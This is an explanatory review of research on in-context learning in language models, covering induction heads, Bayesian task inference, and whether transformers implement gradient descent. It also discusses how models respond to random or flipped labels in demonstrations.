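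In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head, which copies whole words as units of meaning. These concept-level heads handle tasks such as translating a word, while the original type is vital for copying nonsense text verbatim. When the researchers disabled the original type, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

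Neither type is quite enough to complete the prompt *bread: pain, milk: lait, cheese:*. There is no earlier *cheese* to match, and something in the forward pass has to establish that the second word in each pair is the French translation of the first.

### Averaging over tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain this by what a model has to do in pretraining. Documents are coherent. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, while a recipe follows another pattern. A model that works out which pattern it is reading predicts the rest better. Given a prompt, the same ability lets it work out which task the examples share. Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept. With a finite number of tasks θ, the account is

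p(output | prompt) = Σ_θ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt)

The model makes a prediction for each task and averages them, giving each task the weight that it deserves in light of the prompt.

In their example, "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", suppose the model knows only two tasks, giving a person's nationality and giving their occupation. The probabilities here are invented. Before the model sees any examples, occupation has a probability of 0.8 and nationality 0.2. A nationality such as "German" has a probability of 0.5 under the nationality task and 0.05 under the occupation task, because a text about occupations would more probably have said that Einstein was a physicist. For Curie, "Polish" has a probability of 0.6 under nationality and 0.02 under occupation.

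After one example, the weights are proportional to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so nationality now has a probability of 0.10/0.14, or 0.71. The prediction for "Polish" is 0.71 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.02, or about 0.43. A second example repeats the calculation:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
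| 2 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Each example divides the odds on the wrong task by ten, so that task's influence vanishes exponentially. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly general conditions, even though prompts contain jumps that ordinary documents don't. No biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for example. The right task still becomes the most likely if the evidence for it in each example outweighs the confusion these jumps cause. Longer examples help because the inputs themselves contain clues to the task. In experiments on a small artificial language, transformers showed the predicted effects. So did LSTMs, an older type of network without attention, which supports defining in-context learning without reference to transformers.

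The theory describes an ideal model that has fitted its pretraining data exactly. Real language models depart from this ideal. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to obtain expert judgements, cites a 2024 finding by Falck, Wang and Holmes as evidence against the Bayesian view. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's forecasts must have the martingale property. Suppose a model gives heads a 60 per cent chance on the next toss of a coin. If it generates that toss itself and adds it to the prompt, its forecast for the following toss may rise or fall, but the average forecast over the possible outcomes must still be 60 per cent. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this property, so the models' forecasts can't be exactly Bayesian, though averaging over tasks may still be a fair approximation to what they do.

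### Recognising a task and learning a new one

In the table above, the probability of "Polish" approaches 0.6 but never exceeds it, however many examples the prompt contains. The examples indicate which task to perform, but they don't make the model better at it or add any knowledge about Marie Curie. This follows from Xie and colleagues' assumption that the prompt's task is one of those underlying the pretraining data.

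Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar view using PAC theory in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They proved that when pretraining data are a mixture of hidden tasks, a frozen model can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from a prompt. In their setting, this is more about identifying the task than learning it. Experiments in which models did well despite random labels in the demonstrations also suggested this. Others disagree. *Illusion or Algorithm?*, by Niu, Dutta and colleagues, describes a field divided between people who attribute in-context learning to memorised data and people who think models develop a general symbolic algorithm.

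A model learning in context may choose the wrong task or generalise poorly from its examples, and either can happen without the other. The theoretical paper *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) accordingly treats task selection and generalisation as two sources of error.

Both abilities count as learning under von Luxburg and Schölkopf's broad definition of a learning algorithm. Using labelled examples to choose between two stored functions is learning with a very short list of hypotheses. Unlike the second ability, recognition fails when the right function isn't on the list, and an experimenter who controls the list can test for that.

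### How many tasks must a network see?

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to linear regression. A task is a vector w of eight numbers, and each training sequence contains up to 16 examples in which y is w·x plus random noise. The researchers drew M such vectors and used only those in training, with new inputs and noise in every sequence. They then tested the network on vectors not used in training.

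Two ideal predictors serve as yardsticks. The memorising predictor knows the M stored tasks and averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w⁽ⁱ⁾, where p_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w⁽ⁱ⁾·x_j)² / 2σ²)

with σ² the variance of the noise. This is the Bayesian account again, with regression vectors in place of nationalities and occupations. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method, which allows for every possible w and works the answer out from the examples:

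ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. To see the difference, reduce w to a single slope. Let the stored slopes be 1 and 3, the true slope 5, and σ² 0.25, the value in the experiment. After one example with x = 1 and y = 5, the memorising predictor settles on 3, the nearest thing it has, and it will stay there. Ridge regression gives 5/1.25 = 4.0, and after four such examples 20/4.25 = 4.7.

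With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, excellent on those tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression, and the effect of further training changed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more training on the same tasks generally pushed the transformer towards memorising, while above it, more training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

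Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was simply filling the gaps between stored tasks. They blurred the memorising predictor's stored tasks to make its predictions as accurate as possible, and the transformer still did better. When they raised the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only about doubled each time, while the number of stored tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially. So a network trained on a finite list of tasks can learn ones that are not on it.

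They called this behaviour non-Bayesian because a Bayesian who knew the training tasks would have memorised them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, object that whether it is Bayesian depends on the prior one assumes. Ridge regression is also Bayesian if the prior covers every possible task, and the interesting question is why a network comes to act as if it had that prior.

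Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on regression, a classification task and a simpler urn problem. In the urn problem, each sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network must predict the next ball. The memorising predictor infers which of the D urns is in use, while the generalising predictor counts how often each colour has come up and adds one to each count. If there are eight colours and red has come up in 4 of 12 draws, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of (4 + 1)/(12 + 8), or 0.25.

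Across all three settings, the networks' predictions were close to a mixture of the two predictors, with proportions that shifted during training. The log odds in favour of memorising after N training steps followed

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the training loss. ΔK is the extra complexity of the memorising predictor, which has to store every urn. The researchers estimated it by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. In the paper, each predictor's complexity is raised to the power β before the subtraction. At the start of training the second term dominates, so the formula favours the simpler, generalising predictor. As N grows, the first term catches up. With only three fitted constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 for regression and 92 per cent agreement for classification. Wider networks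 memorised more readily, as if complexity were penalised less in them.

This contradicts Raventós and colleagues on one point. They reported that networks trained on a great many tasks moved only towards the general solution, but in the urn experiments even such networks drifted slowly towards memorising. According to the theory, though, the drift can take practically for ever when there are so many tasks that the two predictors hardly differ.

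The terminology can also be misleading. Wurgaft and colleagues equate the memorising predictor, in classification, with in-weights learning. The urn version of this predictor stores its urns in the weights, but it can't answer until the context shows which urn is in use. That is a use of context in the strategy sense of the term, and it is in-context learning under the broad definition.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the network's internals to see whether the two predictors correspond to different circuits. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, so a table of 100 probabilities completely describes a chain with ten states.

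When the network generalises, it relies on an induction head. If *blick* has occurred three times, followed twice by *dax* and once by *wug*, such a head divides its attention among the three matches and predicts *dax* with a probability of two thirds. It needs no knowledge of the training chains. When the network memorises, it uses a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence:

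φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

The last feed-forward network combines this average, the task vector, with the current state and produces the stored probabilities for the chain. To check this, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted according to chain B. Recognition has an advantage when the chain is familiar, because identifying it takes a shorter sequence than estimating its probabilities from scratch.

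With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised and never developed an induction head. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, it generalised first and memorised later. Above 7,000, it should go on generalising indefinitely. This upper threshold is an extrapolation, because no finite training run could establish it directly.

The lower threshold depends on which of two competing circuits develops faster. Slowing the growth of the induction head, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Helping the other circuit by telling the network which chain it was reading raised the threshold tenfold. The upper threshold seems to come from limited capacity. In a simplified version of the task recognition head, removing one hidden layer from the final feed-forward network reduced tenfold the number of chains at which memorising stopped helping.

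However, circuit and ability do not match perfectly. The stripped-down task recognition head also handled new chains, without any induction head, when there were enough training chains and the task vector was large enough to hold all 100 probabilities. Finding a task vector inside a model therefore does not prove that the model is only recognising something it has stored.

The thresholds also don't show where a language model would fall. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, let alone count them.

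## The argument that in-context learning is supervised learning inside the forward pass

A network whose predictions approach ridge regression seems to be doing what a statistician does with a dataset. Some researchers therefore hold that in-context learning is supervised learning, with the demonstrations as the training set and the forward pass as the training run. Different papers supply different parts of the argument, which comes to this:

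1. A transformer can carry out a standard learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, within a forward pass.
2. Transformers trained on suitable tasks come to do so.
3. Pretrained language models also do so when they read demonstrations.
4. Therefore, the demonstrations in a prompt are a training set.

Three claims are easy to confuse here. A model *can be described as* running gradient descent if its outputs match those of gradient descent, or if someone can rearrange its equations into the same form. A transformer *can implement* gradient descent if some choice of weights would make it carry out the steps. It *does implement* gradient descent if its actual weights make it carry them out. Premise 1 requires only that a transformer can implement gradient descent. Premises 2 and 3 require that it does implement it, but much of the evidence for them shows only that the model can be described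 that way.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

The neatest support for premise 1 comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose the task is to find a linear function y = w·x from examples (x_i, y_i). The squared-error loss is ½ Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)², and its gradient is Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i) x_i. If w starts at zero, the gradient is just −Σ_i y_i x_i, so one step of size η gives

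w = η Σ_i y_i x_i

and the prediction for a query x_q is

w·x_q = η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q)

An attention head computes almost the same thing, but ordinary attention converts its dot products into proportions, an operation called the softmax, before using them to weight and add up the value vectors. Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the dot products themselves as weights. If the query vector is x_q, each key is x_i and each value is η y_i, linear attention outputs exactly the prediction above.

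Von Oswald and colleagues constructed matrices that do this when each token contains an input and its label. The query and key matrices pick out the input, and the value matrix picks out the label. (The researchers also divide the loss by the number of examples, which only rescales η.) The w in these equations belongs to a small implicit model that exists only during the forward pass, and is not one of the transformer's weights. The layer makes its prediction without computing w separately.

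Suppose there are two demonstrations, x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = −1. The weights that fit them are w = (2, −1), so the correct answer for the query (1, 1) is 2 − 1 = 1. The query's dot product with each input is 1, so with η = 1 the layer also predicts 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1.

If we replace the second demonstration with x = (1, 1) and y = 1, the right answer for the query is still 1, because the same function generates the new demonstration. But the dot products are now 1 and 2, so the layer predicts 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, even though the query is identical to a demonstration whose label is in the prompt.

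This happens because the two inputs overlap. Both have a 1 in the first coordinate, so a single step counts the evidence about that coordinate twice and arrives at w = (3, 1). Least squares, the standard exact method, corrects for the overlap by multiplying (3, 1) by the inverse of XᵀX, where the rows of X are the inputs. Here XᵀX has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The product is (2, −1), which is the correct w.

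Gradient descent can also reach a prediction of 1, but it needs more steps and a smaller η. With η = ½, the first three steps predict 2, 1.25 and 1.375, and later predictions move slowly towards 1. With η = 1, the predictions are 4, −3, 8 and so on, moving further from 1 at each step. A stack of linear attention layers can perform one step per layer. Each layer subtracts from every label the amount its step added to the prediction for that example, and the next layer works on the remainder. With η = ½, the first layer reduces the labels 2 and 1 to remainders of 0.5 and −1.

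Transformers can implement learning algorithms other than gradient descent. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues used attention and feed-forward layers to build either a gradient step on one example or an update that adds one example to a ridge regression. For inputs with d coordinates, the gradient step needs vectors of a length proportional to d, and the ridge update needs vectors of a length proportional to d². According to *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), later constructions cover least squares and Lasso (a method for functions in which most inputs don't matter), and can choose the strength of a ridge penalty by checking errors on held-out examples.

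Ordinary transformers differ from the simple construction in two ways. First, they use softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax layer could not match a gradient step, although a second head can roughly cancel the error. Second, they usually receive inputs and labels as separate tokens. An extra attention layer can join each pair by copying, much as the first head in an induction circuit does. When the researchers trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, it matched one gradient step instead of two, presumably because the first layer did the copying. Neither difference undermines premise 1, which requires only that suitable weights exist.

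The formula η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q) can also be described as kernel smoothing. It adds up the labels of the demonstrations, giving more weight to those that resemble the query. The in-context predictor in Bryan Chan's mathematical model worked in much the same way and could be explained without gradient descent. For a single layer, then, one gradient step and kernel smoothing are the same calculation. Von Oswald and colleagues accept this, but they point out that the kernel smoothing description stops working for deeper networks, where each layer revises the labels for the next. Describing the calculation as gradient descent therefore adds something distinctive only when there are several layers.

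### What small transformers learn to do

Testing premise 2 requires training a transformer and examining what it learns. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained one with 9.5 million weights from scratch, using only regression problems. Each training prompt listed inputs of 20 numbers each, with their outputs under a linear function that the researchers drew at random for that prompt. On new functions, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1. Least squares needs 20 examples to determine the 20 unknowns, after which its error is zero.

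The network could not have done this by recalling functions from training. It had met 32 million of them, but even the best match among those would leave an error of about 0.2. Another network, which trained on only 10,000 functions, reached a similar accuracy although its best match would have scored about 0.5. (Raventós and colleagues later located the threshold for this kind of generalisation in their own set-up.)

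Garg and colleagues obtained similar results with nonlinear functions. After 100 examples from a small neural network with random weights, the transformer's error was 0.17, the same as that of a new network trained on those examples. On decision trees, its error was 0.12, while that of XGBoost, a popular method for fitting trees, was 0.62, or 0.31 when given only the sign of each input, which is all that these trees use. The comparison favors the transformer, which was trained only on trees of this kind, but none of the familiar algorithms the researchers tried came close to its error. The learning procedure it used for trees was therefore probably not a standard one.

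These results show how well the networks predict, but not how they do it. Von Oswald and colleagues got closer to the mechanism by comparing weights. They trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten examples and ten unknowns, using a new function every time. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices matched the ones they had written down by hand, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. The layer and gradient descent also failed in the same ways. Both got worse at the same rate on inputs larger than those in training, and both diverged when the researchers repeated the same update. When the researchers shrank each update by a quarter, both improved steadily for 50 steps. It is therefore fair to say that this one network implements gradient descent.

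The match also has a mathematical explanation. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, one gradient step is the best that a single linear attention layer can do at this task, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves this. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a related result by Ahn and colleagues, in which the best solution is a step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning rescales the directions in which w moves. Zhao explains that this helps because, if inputs in training usually have the covariance Σ, a rule that rescales by Σ⁻¹ reaches the answer much faster on a typical prompt.

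In the worked example, the preconditioner was the inverse of XᵀX, calculated from the prompt itself. A fixed preconditioner is stored in the weights and can only be right for prompts on average. So even where gradient descent best describes in-context learning, the training distribution has shaped the learning rule, whereas in conventional supervised learning the designer chooses the rule beforehand.

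Deeper linear networks did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant called GD++, which before each step also transforms the inputs:

x_j ← (I − γXXᵀ) x_j

Here X holds the inputs as columns. The transformation shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, which makes the remaining problem easier for gradient descent. A two-layer network that used the same weights twice matched GD++ almost perfectly. For five layers with separate weights, the researchers had to fit ten numbers (a step size and a γ for each layer), and averaging the weights no longer worked. The evidence for these deeper networks is therefore mostly a match in outputs, obtained after fitting some free parameters.

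Gradient descent is a less accurate description of complete transformers, which have softmax attention and feed-forward layers. Akyürek and colleagues trained such networks on linear functions of eight inputs and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. A single-layer network came closest to one step of gradient descent, but the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more came closest to least squares. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many functions fit the data, and the 16-layer network's predictions matched the function with the smallest weights, which is also the conventional least-squares solution. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the network behaved like ridge regression with the penalty that Bayesian theory recommends for that amount of noise.

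They trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to read particular quantities from the activations. On problems with four inputs, a probe could recover Σ_i y_i x_i from about layer 7 and the fitted weights w from about layer 12. In the worked example, a probe would find (3, 1) first and (2, −1) later. We would expect this order if the network computes the answer in stages. But gradient descent and ridge regression both use Σ_i y_i x_i, so finding it doesn't distinguish between them. A probe can also recover information that the network doesn't use.

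At least one small transformer learned a different method. For a line through the origin, the least-squares slope is Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i². Attention is good at multiplying and adding but has no obvious way to divide. Gradient descent in effect divides by repeatedly multiplying and adding, but layer normalisation, another component of the transformer, divides each vector by its own spread. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports a small transformer that relied mainly on layer normalisation to calculate the least-squares answer directly, with some help from a mechanism the researchers did not identify. They had trained it to output the least-squares estimate and had penalised large weights, so different training might give a different result.

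### Testing the algorithm outside its training range

Two procedures that agree on every ordinary problem may disagree on unusual ones, so an obvious test is to give the network unusual problems. Garg and colleagues' network failed when its inputs were three times as large, with an error of 0.58 after 40 examples. This failure doesn't rule out gradient descent, because a step size chosen for small inputs overshoots on large ones.

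Changing the labels is a better test. In both least squares and gradient descent started from zero, predictions are proportional to the labels, so tripling every label triples the prediction and multiplies the squared error by at most nine. When Garg and colleagues tripled the weights of the hidden function, which triples the labels, their network's error rose from 0.0006 to 0.0278, a factor of about 46. The error is still small, but it grew more than it would have if the network were carrying out either algorithm faithfully.

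*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tests this systematically. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns, then changed the distribution of the targets while keeping the input distribution the same. Gradient descent still worked well, as expected, because its convergence speed depends on the inputs. The transformer became much less accurate, and the researchers took this as evidence that it was not running a standard numerical algorithm.

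Naim (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found the same weakness with polynomials. The data had no noise and the examples in each prompt fully determined the function, so a true regression algorithm could have recovered it exactly. Transformers that were almost perfect on familiar problems did much worse when the inputs or the functions came from a new distribution. Naim traced the failure to the final normalisation, which keeps the output within fixed bounds however large the right answer is, and to attention, which tends to concentrate on a few examples.

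Von Oswald's linear layer had no normalisation and no softmax to concentrate its attention, which may be why it kept matching gradient descent outside its training range when complete transformers did not. If so, the theory is exact because of simplifications that are absent from real language models.

### Do pretrained language models do it too?

All of these networks were trained on lists of examples from one family of functions. Language models are trained on ordinary text, where such lists are rare, so premise 3 needs separate evidence. Dai, Sun and colleagues tried to provide it in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022). They removed the softmax from the attention equation and rewrote attention to the demonstrations as a temporary change to a weight matrix. Gradient descent also changes weight matrices, by adding products of error signals and inputs. By analogy, they called the demonstrations'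 value vectors "meta-gradients" and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

In gradient descent, the error signals come from a loss and depend on how far a prediction was from its label. Von Oswald and colleagues specify a loss and derive the update from it, but Dai and colleagues specify none for their meta-gradients. Their rewriting would work just as well for tokens that contain no examples. On its own, their derivation shows only that attention can be described as gradient descent, and only when the softmax is removed.

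They also ran experiments, giving two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, up to 32 demonstrations for each of six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. They fine-tuned copies of the models on the same demonstrations, in the same order and in a single pass, changing only the key and value matrices. Fine-tuning corrected some of the models' answers on the test items, and the two models got an average of 86 and 89 per cent of those items right in context as well.

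High overlap is weaker evidence of a connection if in-context learning gets nearly every item right anyway. On the sentiment task SST-2, the smaller model's overlap was 91.8 per cent, but its in-context accuracy on all items was 92.7 per cent, so the overlap was no higher than one would expect by chance. On SST-5, another sentiment task, the overlap was 66.7 per cent and the accuracy was 45.0 per cent. That gap suggests a connection, though it might only mean that both methods succeed on the easier items.

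Dai and colleagues also compared how the two methods changed the activations. They calculated the cosine between the change that the demonstrations made to the attention output and the change that fine-tuning made. A cosine of 1 means that two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The cosine averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with almost exactly 0 for random changes.

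Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, showed that this baseline was too easy to beat. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the activations to a standard length before subtracting them. This can give two unrelated changes a cosine of 0.25 if the changes are large enough. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

The comparison with untrained models was more damaging. These models can't learn in context, so any similarity they show must have some other source. On the five tasks for which Deutch and colleagues report both, cosine similarity averages 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. On a second measure, which compared changes in the models' attention patterns, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, which leaves a little room for a real resemblance.

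Deutch and colleagues also had an objection of principle. In a forward pass, each layer's computation can depend only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, a layer's gradient also depends on the layers after it, because the error travels backwards from the output. They tried a version of gradient descent that respects the forward order by giving every layer its own prediction and loss. This raised the average cosine from 0.10 to 0.17 and the attention measure from 0.27 to 0.34, which are both still low. However, the measures can detect a resemblance only layer by layer, so they could miss a learning algorithm that was spread across the network in some other way.

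Part of the disagreement is about what "gradient descent" refers to. In von Oswald's work, it changes the few parameters of a small implicit function, while in Dai's it changes the transformer itself. Deutch and colleagues point out that evidence against Dai's version isn't evidence against von Oswald's.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, attacked both. Their main complaint was that researchers had shown that *some* transformer weights perform gradient descent and had then written as if the weights of real language models did so. Von Oswald's construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99 per cent of the entries are zero, and those of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, are far less sparse. It also builds the number of examples into a fixed matrix, although users may supply any number. The point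 about sparsity is weaker than it looks, because Von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices matter, so many other matrices would work equally well.

Shen and colleagues' best argument is that language models often change their answers when the demonstrations in a prompt are reordered. A gradient step on the whole batch sums over the demonstrations, so their order makes no difference, and in-context learning therefore can't be gradient descent of this kind. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can take the examples one at a time, as in Dai's experiments, and order then matters. Shen and colleagues had tested this kind of training as well, and found that LLaMA-7B was still considerably more sensitive to the order of a prompt than to the order of training examples. This makes it less likely that in-context learning is equivalent to sequential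 gradient descent.

They also compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning with the ten most probable after fine-tuning on the same examples. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in a different order. But fine-tuning runs with different settings also had little overlap with each other, so this result is weak evidence that in-context learning isn't a form of gradient descent.

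They also could not search every subset of weights in LLaMA-7B for the implicit model, because there are far too many, so they separately tested the value matrix of one middle layer and of one deep layer. Neither behaved like in-context learning. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis", which summarizes their evidence better than the flat "no" that readers sometimes take from it.

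### What newer work adds

Language models certainly can do regression from a prompt. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 numerical examples of an unfamiliar function. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves, because statisticians know the best possible predictor for them. If K holds the similarities between the examples and k their similarities to the query, this predictor is

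kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Without the inverse, it would be the one-step formula again, with a more general measure of similarity. As in the worked example, the inverse corrects for examples that overlap.

The models' errors fell as the number of examples grew and generally came close to those of the ideal predictor. They were well below the errors of a method that copies the label of the nearest example, so the models were not just looking up a similar case. The tests were the same for Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. These results are good evidence that pretrained models can fit functions to labelled examples, but they concern only the models' predictions, which gradient descent or many other algorithms could produce.

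Other researchers have extended the gradient-descent account to new tasks. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify in this way. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. They construct attention weights that combine the answers in proportion to their scores, as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, would. In their tests, real language models attended more to high-scoring answers and shifted their own output towards them. But any sensible use of the scores would have this effect, and Kaneko and Baldwin say that the correspondence with REINFORCE is exact only under simplifying conditions. *Beyond the Black Box* still lists the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

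### Which premises stand

Premise 1 is proved. Premise 2 is true of a single linear attention layer, whose weights can be compared with the theory one by one, and roughly true of somewhat deeper linear networks. Complete transformers trained on regression learn a general procedure for fitting functions, but the procedure varies with depth and is tied to the training distribution, outside which it stops behaving like any textbook algorithm. Premise 3 is unproven if the algorithm is meant to be gradient descent. The similarity scores that once supported the premise are about as high for models that have learned nothing. The tests against it have covered only a few of the forms gradient descent could take.

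In-context learning could be supervised learning without using gradient descent, because von Luxburg and Schölkopf's definition of a learning algorithm doesn't require it. The results of Akata and colleagues suggest that language models meet that definition, at least for numerical functions. So the failure of Dai's comparison doesn't show that demonstrations can't be a training set. Von Oswald's proof doesn't show that they are one either, since a model that can learn from labels may still answer from what it already knows.

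## How demonstrations in a prompt differ from a training set

A classifier trained from scratch on film reviews labelled by coin toss will do no better than chance on new reviews, because the labels were its only source of information about what separates the two classes. A language model that treated its demonstrations as a training set should fail in the same way when their labels are random.

### Random labels

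Early results suggested that random labels in demonstrations reduce performance very little. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models prompts with 16 demonstrations from classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97 per cent of its improvement from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions even when every label was wrong.

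Other changes to the prompt lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text typically lowered it by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show what kinds of inputs and answers the task involves, and that the model can already match them. They contrasted this with supervised training, which needs correct pairs and improves quickly as the first examples are added, whereas their models improved little after eight demonstrations.

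Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, showed that the effect of random labels depended heavily on how performance was measured. Accuracy records only whether the right label gets the highest probability. If that probability drops from 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy doesn't change, but the log-likelihood falls by 0.46. Kossen and colleagues measured drops of about this size on film reviews when they gave Llama 2 models random labels. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

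They offered further reasons why Min and colleagues had seen so little damage. The damage grows with the number of demonstrations, and Min and colleagues used only 16. Larger models lose more accuracy, and only one of Min's models had over 20 billion weights. Some of the tasks were also so hard that the models' accuracy was already near chance, so it could not fall much further.

Kossen and colleagues then tested models on a task they could not have seen in pretraining, which was to identify which of two researchers on the paper had written each of their private messages to one another. Llama 2 models did better than chance, and larger ones did better still. The models must have learned something from the labels in the prompt, as they would from a training set. With film reviews, however, a language model can also draw on what it learned in pretraining about which labels go with which inputs,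 and random labels in the prompt don't remove that knowledge.

### Flipped labels

Labels that are consistently wrong are a harder test. An ordinary classifier treats labels as arbitrary symbols, so it learns to call good reviews "negative" as easily as "positive". A language model has already learned what both words mean from its training text, and it has to override those meanings to follow the demonstrations.

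Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score well below 50 per cent. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7 per cent. The GPT-3 models fell no further than chance. The paper concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger.

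Training a model to follow instructions apparently makes it better at learning new pairings of inputs and labels, but also more likely to keep using the old ones. With the labels "foo" and "bar", which have no relevant meaning, the instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM beat the originals. With flipped labels, the original PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

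Kossen and colleagues disputed the claim about size for both small and large models. They found that smaller models did change their predictions in response to flipped labels, and that large ones never fully overcame their prior knowledge. Accuracy on the flipped labels rose above chance, but the predictions stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap stopped shrinking as demonstrations filled the context window. When the labels were A and B, the models learned either assignment equally well. Since the rule was equally hard in both directions, the difficulty with flipped labels came from the meanings of the label words.

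The plateau matters more for the comparison with supervised learning than the slow start does. Suppose a Bayesian learner begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the flipped labelling, and each demonstration doubles the odds in its favour. About ten demonstrations make the odds even, and ten more make them 1,000 to 1 in favour. Such a learner starts late but ends up just as certain. Kossen and colleagues inferred from the plateau that language models would not become as certain, but this is an extrapolation because the context window had no room for more demonstrations.

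### Conflicting labels in newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on one answer for small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. With eight correctly labelled film reviews in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5 per cent accurate. With flipped labels, its accuracy was 47.4 per cent, so it followed neither the original labelling nor the flipped one. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, flipped demonstrations raised accuracy from 40.6 per cent with no demonstrations to 71.6 per cent, much as wrong labels had helped in Min's experiments.

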